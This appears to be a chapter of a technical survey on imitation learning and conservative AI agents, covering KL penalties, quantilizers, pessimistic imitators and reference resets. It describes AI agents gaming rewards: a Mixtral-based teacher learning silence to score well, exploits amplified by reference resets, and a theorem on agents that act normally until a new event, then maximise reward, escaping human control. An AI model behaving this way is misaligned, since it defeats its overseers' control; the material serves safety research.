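### Situations nobody demonstrated

A clone is most accurate in situations like those in its training data. One mistake can take it into a situation the demonstrators never faced, where its next action may be little better than a guess.

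To see how this adds up, take a task of T steps in which each wrong step costs 1. While the clone is still on the demonstrators' path, it errs with probability ε at each step. If it errs for the first time at step t and never recovers, it pays for that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Its expected cost is therefore at most

Σ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

where the sum runs over t from 1 to T. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.055 for a task of 10 steps and 5.05 for a task of 100 steps. The task is ten times as long and the bound is about ninety times as large. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the cost of imitation can grow with the square of the horizon in this way.

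If the clone always gets back to the path within k steps, the expected cost is at most εTk, which grows only in proportion to T. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a method for teaching the clone to recover. The clone acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the designer adds those answers to the record. Like the live-mentor designs, this method needs a demonstrator who is still available.

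Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that plain cloning can sometimes avoid the growth too. In a simplified version of their argument, there are N deterministic candidate policies, including the demonstrator's, and the record holds n complete runs. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator at some point in more than a fraction δ of runs matches the whole record with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. The chance that any such candidate matches it is at most N(1 − δ)ⁿ, which is below N e^(−δn). With a million candidates and 1,000 runs, this is less than 5 percent when δ is 0.017. So a clone that matches the record very probably departs from the demonstrator in fewer than 2 percent of runs, however long a run is.

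This is consistent with the older result. With an error rate of ε per step, the clone can go wrong in a fraction of up to Tε of its runs, and if each bad run loses up to T, the average loss can reach T²ε. The newer argument limits error per run rather than per step. Task length still matters if a long run can do more damage than a short one, or if long tasks need a larger set of candidate policies. The clone also needs more data when demonstrators vary their behavior.

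### Things the demonstrator knew

More data cannot fix a record that leaves out the reason for an action. Suppose drivers pull over when they hear a siren, but the record contains only images from a front-facing camera. If a siren sounds in 2 percent of otherwise identical scenes, the best-fitting clone pulls over at random 2 percent of the time. It matches the drivers' overall frequency exactly, but fails to pull over for 98 percent of sirens and sometimes pulls over when there is none.

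Giving a clone more information can make it worse if that information is a result of the action. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the example of a car with a brake light on its dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking very well. A clone that relies on the light may keep braking once it has started, but it can't use the light to decide when to start.

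### Choices that people refused

Logs usually record what people did, and sometimes only what a supervisor approved, so refusals are easily lost. Suppose a translation firm receives 1,000 requests, turns down 200 and keeps records only of finished jobs. A table fitted to those records gives refusing a probability of zero, so the clone accepts all 1,000 requests, including the 200 its demonstrators turned down. The earlier suggestion that an AI system should prefer solutions people have already used and approved has this weakness too, unless somebody also records what people rejected.

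The results of refused actions are missing as well. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. If it has always turned down people with irregular incomes, its records don't show whether they would have repaid. A model in which they would repay and one in which they wouldn't both remain plausible, so an agent that needs every plausible model to agree will keep turning these people down.

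### Good behavior that the reference model has almost lost

A reference model can lose a good behavior even if nobody rejected it. Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it to imitate a larger one. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that distillation tends to drop rare behaviors, and that these are hard to restore by later training on people's preferences if the distilled model is the reference.

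In their simulations, Cha and Cho sharpen the larger model's distribution before the smaller one learns from it. They raise each probability to a power, such as 1.25, and rescale. If a model has two possible behaviors, this lowers a 10 percent probability to about 6 percent. A behavior that starts at 0.1 percent falls to about 0.02 percent, a loss of over four-fifths.

The KL penalty then makes recovery harder. In the previous section's example, a reward of 1 with β = 0.1 raised an answer's probability from 0.001 to about 96 percent. With the same reward and β, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million reaches only about 2 percent. A designer can compensate by weakening the penalty, and with β = 0.05 the answer would reach 99.8 percent. But a weaker penalty doesn't help at the start of training if the model never produces the answer, because it can't learn from rewards for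 answers it doesn't produce. In 10,000 samples, an answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 1 percent chance of appearing.

Cha and Cho tested the order of training and distillation on a simulated distribution with eight clusters, one of which was the target. They either trained a larger model with six clusters toward the target and then distilled it, or distilled it to three or four clusters and then trained it. Across 20 runs per setting, training before distillation generally gave higher rewards and more consistent results.

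The same advantage appeared with SmolLM2, a family of small language models, but this is weaker evidence about rare behavior. The reward in that test favored text to which a low-temperature model assigned high probability, so the target was common text. The better procedure also used a model with 360 million parameters for preference training, rather than 135 million, which could account for some of the difference.

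### Effects on the permitted set

The example with two ideals on a line, 3 under model A and 7 under model B, shows the effects of these errors under the unanimity rule. In the table, "0 or 10" means a default that picks 0 half the time and 10 half the time, and "mostly 0" means one that picks 0 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise.

| Source of error | Default without the error | Permitted set | Default with the error | Permitted set |
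|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias toward 0 | 2 | (2, 4) | 0 | (0, 6) |
| Bias toward 4 | 2 | (2, 4) | 4 | empty |
| Averaging | 0 or 10 | (2, 8) | 5 | empty |
| Drift to the left | 2 | (2, 4) | −1 | (−1, 7) |
| Loss of refused actions | 0 or 10 | (2, 8) | 0 | (0, 6) |
| Loss of a rare action | mostly 0 | (0.3, 5.7) | 0 | (0, 6) |

A bias toward inaction can therefore make the agent either freer or more restricted, depending on where inaction lies. If doing nothing corresponds to 0, the bias makes the default worse under both models, and the permitted set grows from (2, 4) to (0, 6), as follows from the proof about worse defaults. The agent may now choose 1, which is worse under both models than what unbiased demonstrators would have done. It may also choose 5, which has a loss of 2 if model A is right, compared with 1 for the unbiased default. If doing nothing corresponds to 4, the same bias leaves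 the agent unable to move.

Averaging still leaves the agent stuck at 5. But suppose there is an obstacle at 5 and both models assign a loss of 20 to hitting it. The rule then permits any other action between −13 and 23, so the agent can steer around the obstacle, though it could also swerve much further than any demonstrator did. If none of its plausible models includes the obstacle, the agent stays at 5 and hits it. The rule can correct a bad default only when the agent's models of the world account for what is wrong with it.

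Hidden information doesn't appear in the table because it leaves the permitted set empty either way. Suppose the demonstrators knew which model was right and always chose its ideal, for a loss of zero. A clone without that knowledge picks 3 or 7 at random, with an expected loss of 2 under each model. No action does better under both models, because the two losses for any action add up to at least 4, so the agent keeps a default that is worse than the people it copied.

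In the row on refused actions, a supervisor has rejected every 10, so only the zeros remain in the log. The permitted set gains some actions near 0 and loses those from 6 up to 8, because the new default is worse under model B but better under model A. The rare action in the last row, 3, stays permitted even after it disappears from the default, because the unanimity rule depends only on whether an action is better than the default. A KL penalty or a quantilizer would rule out 3.

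The effect of drift is harder to predict, because an agent in unfamiliar situations usually has more models it considers plausible as well as a worse default. If the default is −1 and A and B are its only models, the agent may choose anything up to 7. If it also can't rule out a model whose ideal is −1, it has to stay at −1.

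## What happens when an agent optimises around an imitation

Small errors in an imitation may do little harm if the agent only samples from it. They matter more when a designer rewards the agent and relies on the imitation to constrain it, because the agent can seek out errors that increase its reward. In their 2024 paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitation may constrain the agent very little. They also propose a more cautious kind of imitation that would avoid the problem.

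### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Let τ be the policy of a trusted person, β a base policy trained to imitate that person, and π the agent's final policy. Training makes KL(τ ‖ β) small, and the penalty keeps KL(π ‖ β) small. The designer wants KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but keeping the other two small does not guarantee this.

For example, suppose the person always chooses tails over heads, and the trained base policy chooses heads 0.5 percent of the time. Then KL(τ ‖ β) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005, which is a very good fit. If the agent copies the base policy exactly, KL(π ‖ β) is zero, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite because the agent sometimes chooses heads and the person never does. KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite for any nonzero error, however small.

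This agent does little damage, since it chooses heads only once in 200 tosses. An agent that gains from heads would do so more often. The three policies are related by

KL(π ‖ τ) = KL(π ‖ β) + Σ π(a) ln( β(a) / τ(a) ).

The last term is large when the agent favours actions that the base policy makes more likely than the person does, so the agent's choices determine which of the base policy's errors contribute to it. Training does little to control the term, because it weights errors by how often the person takes each action, and the person rarely or never takes the actions that make the term large.

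A designer could instead try to train the base policy to make the reverse divergence, KL(β ‖ τ), small. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* finds that, for this problem, a learner does better with full feedback from the teacher than with the teacher's actions alone. A human demonstrator normally provides only actions. The learner gets neither kind of feedback in situations that nobody visits.

### A policy that waits for something new

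Theorem 1, the main result in Cohen and colleagues' paper, concerns the ideal imitator from earlier, which averages over every computable model of the demonstrator. Call this imitator ξ. Trusted people act first, and then an agent takes over with ξ as its base policy. The theorem uses these symbols:

- h is the history so far, meaning every action and observation before the agent's action at step t.
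- U is the utility function, which gives each complete history of m steps a score between 0 and 1.
- V(π) is the expected utility of following policy π from h onward, with ξ also predicting the observations, and V* is the highest value any policy can reach.
- v is any target below V*.
- E is an event, such as the first snowfall, that happens for the first time at step t.
- K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, which may be a utility function, a number, or a test of whether E has happened.
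- ξ(h) is the probability the imitator gave to the history.
- d is a constant that covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

For every U and every E, there is a policy π with V(π) > v and

KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ ln 2, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h)).

The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, under whichever observations make it largest. The printed theorem divides by log 2 where the proof multiplies, so its bound is true but looser than the one the proof gives. The last term in Δ is the hardest to interpret, but v can take any value below V*, so a suitable choice of v may make v ξ(h) easy to describe.

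The proof starts with a program π* that searches for a policy worth more than v and then follows it. For any model ν of the demonstrator, there is a program ν′ that behaves like ν until E happens and like π* afterwards. ν′ is at most Δ bits longer than ν, and each extra bit halves the prior weight, so ν′ has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of ν.

Until E happens, ν and ν′ make identical predictions. No demonstration can favour one over the other, so their relative weights stay the same. Every model has a partner of this kind, and the weights of all the models sum to one. When E first happens, the partners therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight between them, and from then on they all predict π*. Since the imitator averages over its models,

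ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) π*(actions)

for every possible sequence of actions. The logarithm of π*/ξ is then at most Δ ln 2 for every sequence. The KL divergence is an average of these logarithms, so it cannot exceed Δ ln 2 either.

Suppose Δ is 20 bits and the imitator has learned from a careful driver. The imitator still assigns a probability of about one in a million to driving normally until the first snowfall and then doing whatever earns the most reward. An agent that only sampled from the imitator would almost never do this, but one trained on reward could do it every time, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of 13.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At β = 0.1 per nat, the penalty is 1.39 units of reward. If the new policy earns an extra 0.01 per step, the gain offsets the penalty after 139 steps.

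Even with a strict cap of 1 nat, the agent could make the switch about 9.5 percent of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 choosing among complete plans would make it at most about once in 100,000 attempts. In a related approach, *SPoRt* (2025) uses a maximum ratio between policies to bound the probability that a newly trained policy violates a safety condition.

Some other measures of distance, such as total variation distance, would be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a cap of 0.1, an agent could move ten percentage points of probability to the action with the highest expected reward, even if the trusted person never took it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, only actions that maximise expected utility become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect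 copy of the person. A KL limit at least rules out actions that the base policy never takes.

Cohen and colleagues need a premise beyond Theorem 1 to conclude that the new policy is harmful. The premise is that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be bad for people. Their example is an agent that can secure maximum reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If the premise holds, a KL limit above Δ ln 2 allows such a policy, even if the people in the training data would never have behaved that way.

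### Why more demonstrations barely help

In the earlier example of the cautious and bold drivers, the bold model lost weight each time the driver stayed behind a tractor. Another model could be cautious until the first snowfall and bold afterwards. Until it snows, this model loses no weight to the cautious one, however many tractors the driver meets.

More data can help because it leaves fewer simple events that have yet to happen. Once snow is in the record, a model that changes its behaviour must do so at some other event, which may take longer to describe. But the simple events run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm.

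The proof uses the time step count. Reaching step T is always a new event, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. For example, step 10⁷ is still to come after a million steps, and step 10¹⁰ is still to come after a billion, though it takes hardly any more code to specify than 10⁷.

The result does not guarantee that a simple new event will happen soon. For example, step 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe, but no agent will reach it. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on how often simple new events occur. Cohen and colleagues think they occur often, and point out that self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

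### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent whose base policy was a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a chat with a student, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A separate model scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

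The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead gave the agent a total KL budget for each conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

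The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. They used most of their 20 nats in the first few lines. Once the transcript contained several empty exchanges, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none. The agents with 10 nats didn't have enough to change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but they used nearly all of them to move in that direction, with moderate success.

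The researchers then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This lowered the average divergence per token, but empty lines were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. Once an agent has used some of its budget to change the pattern of a conversation, a longer conversation gives it more time in the new pattern. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

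They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

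GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model in 2024, but the margins are wide and the silent transcripts are easy to recognise as poor teaching.

An agent that always does something the base model does in one conversation out of 22,000 diverges from that model by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence after a remark like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents are further from people than from Mixtral, as in the coin example. This is a judgement about the training data, not a measurement.

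The experiment supports three steps of the argument: Mixtral gave some probability to behaviour that its human sources would probably avoid, reinforcement learning found that behaviour, and the behaviour incurred little penalty because it was simple. These steps may also help explain why Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising an imperfect reward eventually lowers the true reward as a policy moves away from its base.

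A fourth step, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple to describe, remains untested. Silence probably earned the highest reward here, but it is simple for other reasons. The agents also changed their behaviour without waiting for a new kind of event. The experiment used only one base model, so it couldn't show whether more training data would help. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, although its training minimises the same divergence from its data.

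### Giving every leading model a veto

The proof of Theorem 1 depends on averaging, which lets a single model raise the probability of an action. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend using the help-seeking imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the base policy instead. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any leading model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

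To find the leading models, the imitator ranks them all by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The first three pass, and the fourth fails because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. With M as the set of leading models, the base policy is

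ν_α(a | h) = the minimum of ν(a | h) over all ν in M.

The guarantee requires the true model of the demonstrator, μ, to stay in M. Its weight after a history h is w(μ) μ(h)/ξ(h), where w(μ) is its prior weight and ξ is the average over all the models. This weight falls to α only if the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) reaches w(μ)/α. When the data come from μ, the probability that this ratio ever reaches a number c is at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. The true model therefore stays in M forever with probability at least 1 − α/w(μ). If its prior weight is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, this probability is at least 99 percent.

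As long as μ is in M, the minimum cannot exceed μ's own probability for any action. For any policy π,

KL(π ‖ ν_α) − KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(a) ln( μ(a) / ν_α(a) ) ≥ 0,

because no logarithm in the sum is negative. An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never take some action, the agent can't take it either. A model that behaves normally until the first snowfall and then maximises reward may still be in M, but it can't raise any action's probability above what the true model allows.

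Under this unanimity rule, the imitator may take an action on its own with probability p only if every leading model of the demonstrator gives that action a probability of at least p. When the models disagree, the imitator's default is whatever the demonstrator chooses when asked.

Asking for help can still change how often things happen. When its leading models are the cautious and bold drivers, the imitator stays behind the tractor half the time and asks the driver for help the other half. If the true driver is the bold one, they stay behind half the times they are asked. The car therefore stays behind 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the driver always drove.

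In general, an imitator that asks with probability θ can make an action at most 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to prove that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely when the imitator takes over, provided the world and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way whoever took it. But the bound on an event's probability under the imitator is loose, because it shrinks only with the cube of a logarithm as the event becomes rarer under the demonstrator.

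### What the veto costs

An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and save nobody any work. Let θ_t be the probability that the imitator asks at step t, and let |A| be the number of available actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[ Σ θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w(μ) + 12),

where the sum runs over all time. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must tend to zero. The total number of requests can still be infinite. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum but the imitator would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in the first million.

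The bound is too weak to be useful in planning. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the right-hand side is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹, so the bound allows the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any agent will run. The imitator in the simulated travel agency asked far less often, even though α was only 10⁻¹⁴. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether they can improve the dependence on α. They suggest starting with a run of demonstrations, which would quickly raise the true model's weight if many of the other models predicted something different.

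Even rare disagreement is a problem for long outputs. If disagreement among the leading models gives the imitator a 1 percent chance of asking for help at each word, it finishes a 500-word answer without asking only about 0.7 percent of the time. If every action has zero probability under at least one of these models, any policy that always acts has infinite KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the agent refuse to act. A designer could give refusals a utility of zero, which encourages the agent to act whenever its KL limit allows.

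The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models and α to be well below its prior weight. Nobody knows that weight in advance, and no computer model will match a person exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest that a close approximation might be enough, but they do not prove it.

The largest obstacle is computation, since the imitator has to track an enormous set of models. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their proposal with a language model because nobody knew how to approximate it at that scale. An ensemble of a few trained models might be a start, but if all of them shared an error, none would block it. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

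Keeping an agent's behaviour close to a person's also limits what it can achieve. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first disagreed, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps needed to get there. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They aim for performance that is somewhat better than human and avoids catastrophe, and offer no way to reach the best possible performance.

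### Later attempts to make caution practical

One response is to make the agent cautious about the world instead of about the demonstrator. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose models also allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new situation and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below.

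The design uses the reasoning behind Theorem 1 to the designer's advantage. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this one can't rule out a world that is normal until E happens and then gives the lowest reward, here −L, forever. If the agent assigns that outcome probability p, the value it expects is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is one million, the agent hands over control when p is about two in a million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for a large enough L, the optimising part of the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor does.

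Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L the proof requires, and the bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L. If the mentors are short programs, the agent never takes an action that all of them would rule out, which resembles the guarantee for the pessimistic imitator. A human mentor is not a short program, so with people the guarantee covers only events that are simple to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent is not computable and that it avoids good new outcomes along with bad ones. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

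*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a more practical method called SOOPER. The agent uses learned models of its surroundings to explore and to decide when to fall back on a conservative policy. The method guarantees safety during learning and has worked on real hardware. But it starts from an already conservative policy, so it doesn't solve the problem of learning one from people.

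*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a version of the minimum rule that can be run with a handful of existing models. Suppose there are k models and the designer believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an answer from one model at random and looks up the probability each model assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. Otherwise it draws again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. When s is 1, the first average is just the lowest probability, which the pessimistic imitator also uses.

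The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. Increasing R makes the algorithm answer more often but weakens this limit. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the probability of no answer is at most 0.9^R, or about 35 percent for R = 10. In a small test with image models, one of which hid messages in its pictures, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden message. It gave no answer for 37 percent of prompts when R was 1, but answered every prompt when R was 4.

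The overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with text length, so the algorithm could refuse nearly everything when texts are long. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short, tightly specified answers. They leave open how to use it over many interactions, the setting in which an agent with a lifetime KL budget could wait for a good time to use that budget.

The reward model can also be made cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares language models trained with an ordinary reward model and with one tuned to be pessimistic. The KL penalty greatly improved results with the ordinary reward, but training with the pessimistic reward worked better without it, so a policy can be far from its reference without exploiting errors in the reward. This partly answers Cohen and colleagues, because an agent with a sound reward needs less restraint.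 But their theorem concerns events that have never happened before, and the reward model would have to remain pessimistic about those too.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues keep the reference policy but choose the limit differently. They use data from a reference policy already known to be safe to decide how far an optimised but untested policy may depart from it. The method requires a safe reference policy, and an imitation that is accurate on average may still be unsafe.

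## Learning the default from the agent's own past behaviour

Human demonstrators are expensive and often unavailable, but an agent always has a record of its own past behaviour. A designer can use that record as the default, so that an agent in doubt does what it did before. However, the record changes whenever the agent acts. Small departures from the default become part of it, and over time they can take the agent a long way from where it started, even if it never tries to shift its default.

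### Four ways to use the record

Write d_t for the default in round t and a_t for the action the agent takes in that round. The next default can come from the record in at least four ways:

- With a last-action default, the agent's next default is whatever it just did, so d_{t+1} = a_t.
- A running average moves only part of the way, with d_{t+1} = η d_t + (1 − η) a_t. If η is 0.9, the default moves a tenth of the way toward each new action.
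- With retrieval, the agent stores each problem alongside what it did. When it meets a new problem, it looks up the most similar one in memory and treats the remembered action as the default.
- With a reference reset, the designer replaces the base policy with the agent's current policy at intervals during training.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) applies the running average to language models. The method averages the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses the averaged model as the reference in the KL penalty. Moving references are older than the fixed kind now common in language-model training. Cha and Cho point out that PPO, the algorithm behind much early work on language models, originally compared each policy with the version just before it. Developers who trained models on human preferences kept the algorithm but used the model they started from as a fixed reference.

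### Improvements on improvements

Suppose the agent faces the same problem every round, uses its last action as its default, and follows the unanimity rule. Suppose also that new evidence only ever removes models from the plausible set. Any model p that is still plausible after n moves was plausible at every earlier move too, so each of those moves had to be an improvement under p:

E_p[u(d_n)] > E_p[u(d_{n−1})] > … > E_p[u(d_0)].

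The agent compared each action only with the one before it, but the last action still beats the first default under every surviving model. This is because each model gives every action a single score, which makes its ranking transitive.

The set of permitted actions shrinks as the agent moves. In the example with ideals of 3 under model A and 7 under model B, a default of 0 permits every action strictly between 0 and 6. If the agent moves to 1, the permitted set becomes (1, 5), and it can no longer choose 5.5. If it moves to 4, it has to stay there until evidence rules out one of the models.

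Suppose the evidence then rules out A. The agent may now move from 4 to 7, which is better than 0 under B. Under A, 7 is worse than 0, with a loss of 4 rather than 3. That doesn't matter if A was false, but the guarantee doesn't help if the agent discarded A by mistake. A default fixed at 0 has the same weakness, because it also permits 7 once A is ruled out.

The result extends to running averages if every model's utility function is concave, meaning that the utility of a weighted average of two actions is at least the weighted average of their utilities. Losses based on distance have this property. If a is better than d under some model, concavity makes any point between them better than d too.

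### How the default can drift anyway

Evidence can make new models plausible as well as rule out old ones. Suppose the agent has moved from 0 to 5 when surprising evidence makes model C plausible, and C's ideal action is −1. Under C, the move raised the agent's loss from 1 to 6. The agent can't go back, because A and B both rank 5 above 0. If its default had stayed at 0, it would now return there, since no action beats 0 under all three models. The guarantee covers only models that were plausible at every step. If the set of plausible models changes completely between rounds, the agent can cycle through the same actions even though each move is an improvement under every model plausible at the time.

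The problem can also change after the agent has learned a default. Suppose the agent has settled at 5, and the ideals then move to −1 under A and 1 under B. The original default of 0 would now have a loss of 1 under either model, while 5 has losses of 6 and 4. With 5 as its default, the agent may choose anything strictly between −3 and 5, including 4, which is worse than 0 under both models. An agent that retrieves its defaults from memory runs this risk constantly, because the remembered problem is rarely identical to the present one.

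A designer might let the agent accept small increases in loss, since the strict rule often leaves it unable to move. If each move may raise the loss by up to e under each model, n moves may raise it by up to n × e. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that starts at 3 can slide to −2 in 50 moves, perhaps because actions further left take less effort. Its loss rises from 0 to 5 under A and from 4 to 9 under B. If the default had stayed at 3, the same tolerance would never have let the agent go below 2.9.

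Errors in the agent's estimates can accumulate if it re-estimates its actions every round. Suppose each estimate of an action's expected utility can be off by up to ε in either direction. A move that looks like an improvement can then lower expected utility by nearly 2ε. If the agent estimates each action once and keeps the figure, the estimates form a chain like the one above, and the total loss stays below 2ε however often it moves. If it makes new estimates every round, the total loss over n moves can be nearly 2nε.

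The agent can also copy its default inaccurately. If each copy is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the default typically drifts about 1 unit in 100 rounds. The unanimity rule doesn't correct this drift between 3 and 7, because it permits no moves there. Outside that range, it permits the agent to move back but doesn't require it to.

A running average can also steer the default into an obstacle, just as averaging drivers who pass it on different sides can. If the obstacle is at 1, the current default is −1 and the agent steers to 3, a running average with η = 0.5 sets the next default to 1. A mixture of the two actions would avoid this. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks may not, because the averaged network need not behave like a mixture of the original two.

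### Refitting a quantilizer to its own output

A quantilizer with fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. If a designer fits a new base policy to the quantilizer's output and quantilizes again, the two factors multiply. After n rounds,

Q_n(a) ≤ D(a)/qⁿ,

where D is the original base policy and Q_n is the policy after the last round. If the scores stay the same, this is exactly what a single quantilizer with fraction qⁿ would do, since the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth.

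With q = 0.1, an action that the demonstrators took once in a million times can reach a probability of one in a thousand after three rounds. If it has the highest score, the agent is certain to take it after six. By then the agent has become the kind of maximiser that quantilizers were meant to replace. MIRI gives the example of a maximiser that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

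A designer who knows the number of rounds in advance can preserve the original limit by using a fraction of q^(1/n) in each round. For ten rounds and an overall factor of ten (q = 0.1), that fraction is 0.79, so each round discards only the worst fifth of the base policy's actions.

Refitting can also reduce variety when no action has an advantage. Suppose the base policy chooses between two equally good actions half the time each. In every round, the designer records 100 of the agent's actions and fits a table to them. Chance makes the split slightly uneven, and the next round starts from there. On average, the probability that two actions drawn from the policy differ falls by 1 percent a round, from 0.5 to about 0.18 after 100 rounds. Eventually one of the actions disappears from the record, and its probability stays at zero in every later round. Rare actions disappear sooner. An action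 with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 recorded choices.

### Resetting the reference in a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each action's base probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. A reference reset makes the result the new base policy, so the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After n rounds,

π_n(a) ∝ π_0(a) exp(nR(a)/β).

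Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is also the optimal policy for a single round with a penalty of strength β/n. Resetting the reference therefore has the same effect on the optimum as weakening the penalty.

Suppose the original model produces a reward exploit, an answer that scores well without being good, with probability 0.001. The exploit earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.5. Each round then multiplies the odds of the exploit by e², or about 7.4.

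| Round | Probability of the exploit | Divergence from the current reference (nats) | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 6.43 |

With a fixed reference, the probability would stay at 0.007 however long training continued, but with resets it reaches 0.96. No round takes the policy more than half a nat from its current reference, and the divergences from all five rounds add up to less than 1 nat, yet the final policy is more than 6 nats from the original model. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference would therefore miss most of the change, and would see that divergence fall in the last round.

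Resets also make mistakes harder to undo. Suppose the developer notices the exploit after round three and corrects the reward, so that the exploit earns 0 like everything else. The optimal policy's probability of using the exploit returns to 0.001 under the original reference, but stays at 0.29 under the reference from round three, because the agent no longer gains any reward by departing from its default.

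A running average slows the process but doesn't stop it. Suppose the parameters are the log-odds of each action, and the reference moves a tenth of the way toward the optimal policy each round. Fifty rounds then shift the reference as far as five full resets would.

### Resets in practice

Developers reset the reference because training can stall if it stays fixed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the policy's accumulated divergence from the reference eventually dominates the objective, so training on automatically checked tasks stalls after a few hundred steps. A reset removes the accumulated penalty, so the policy can change again.

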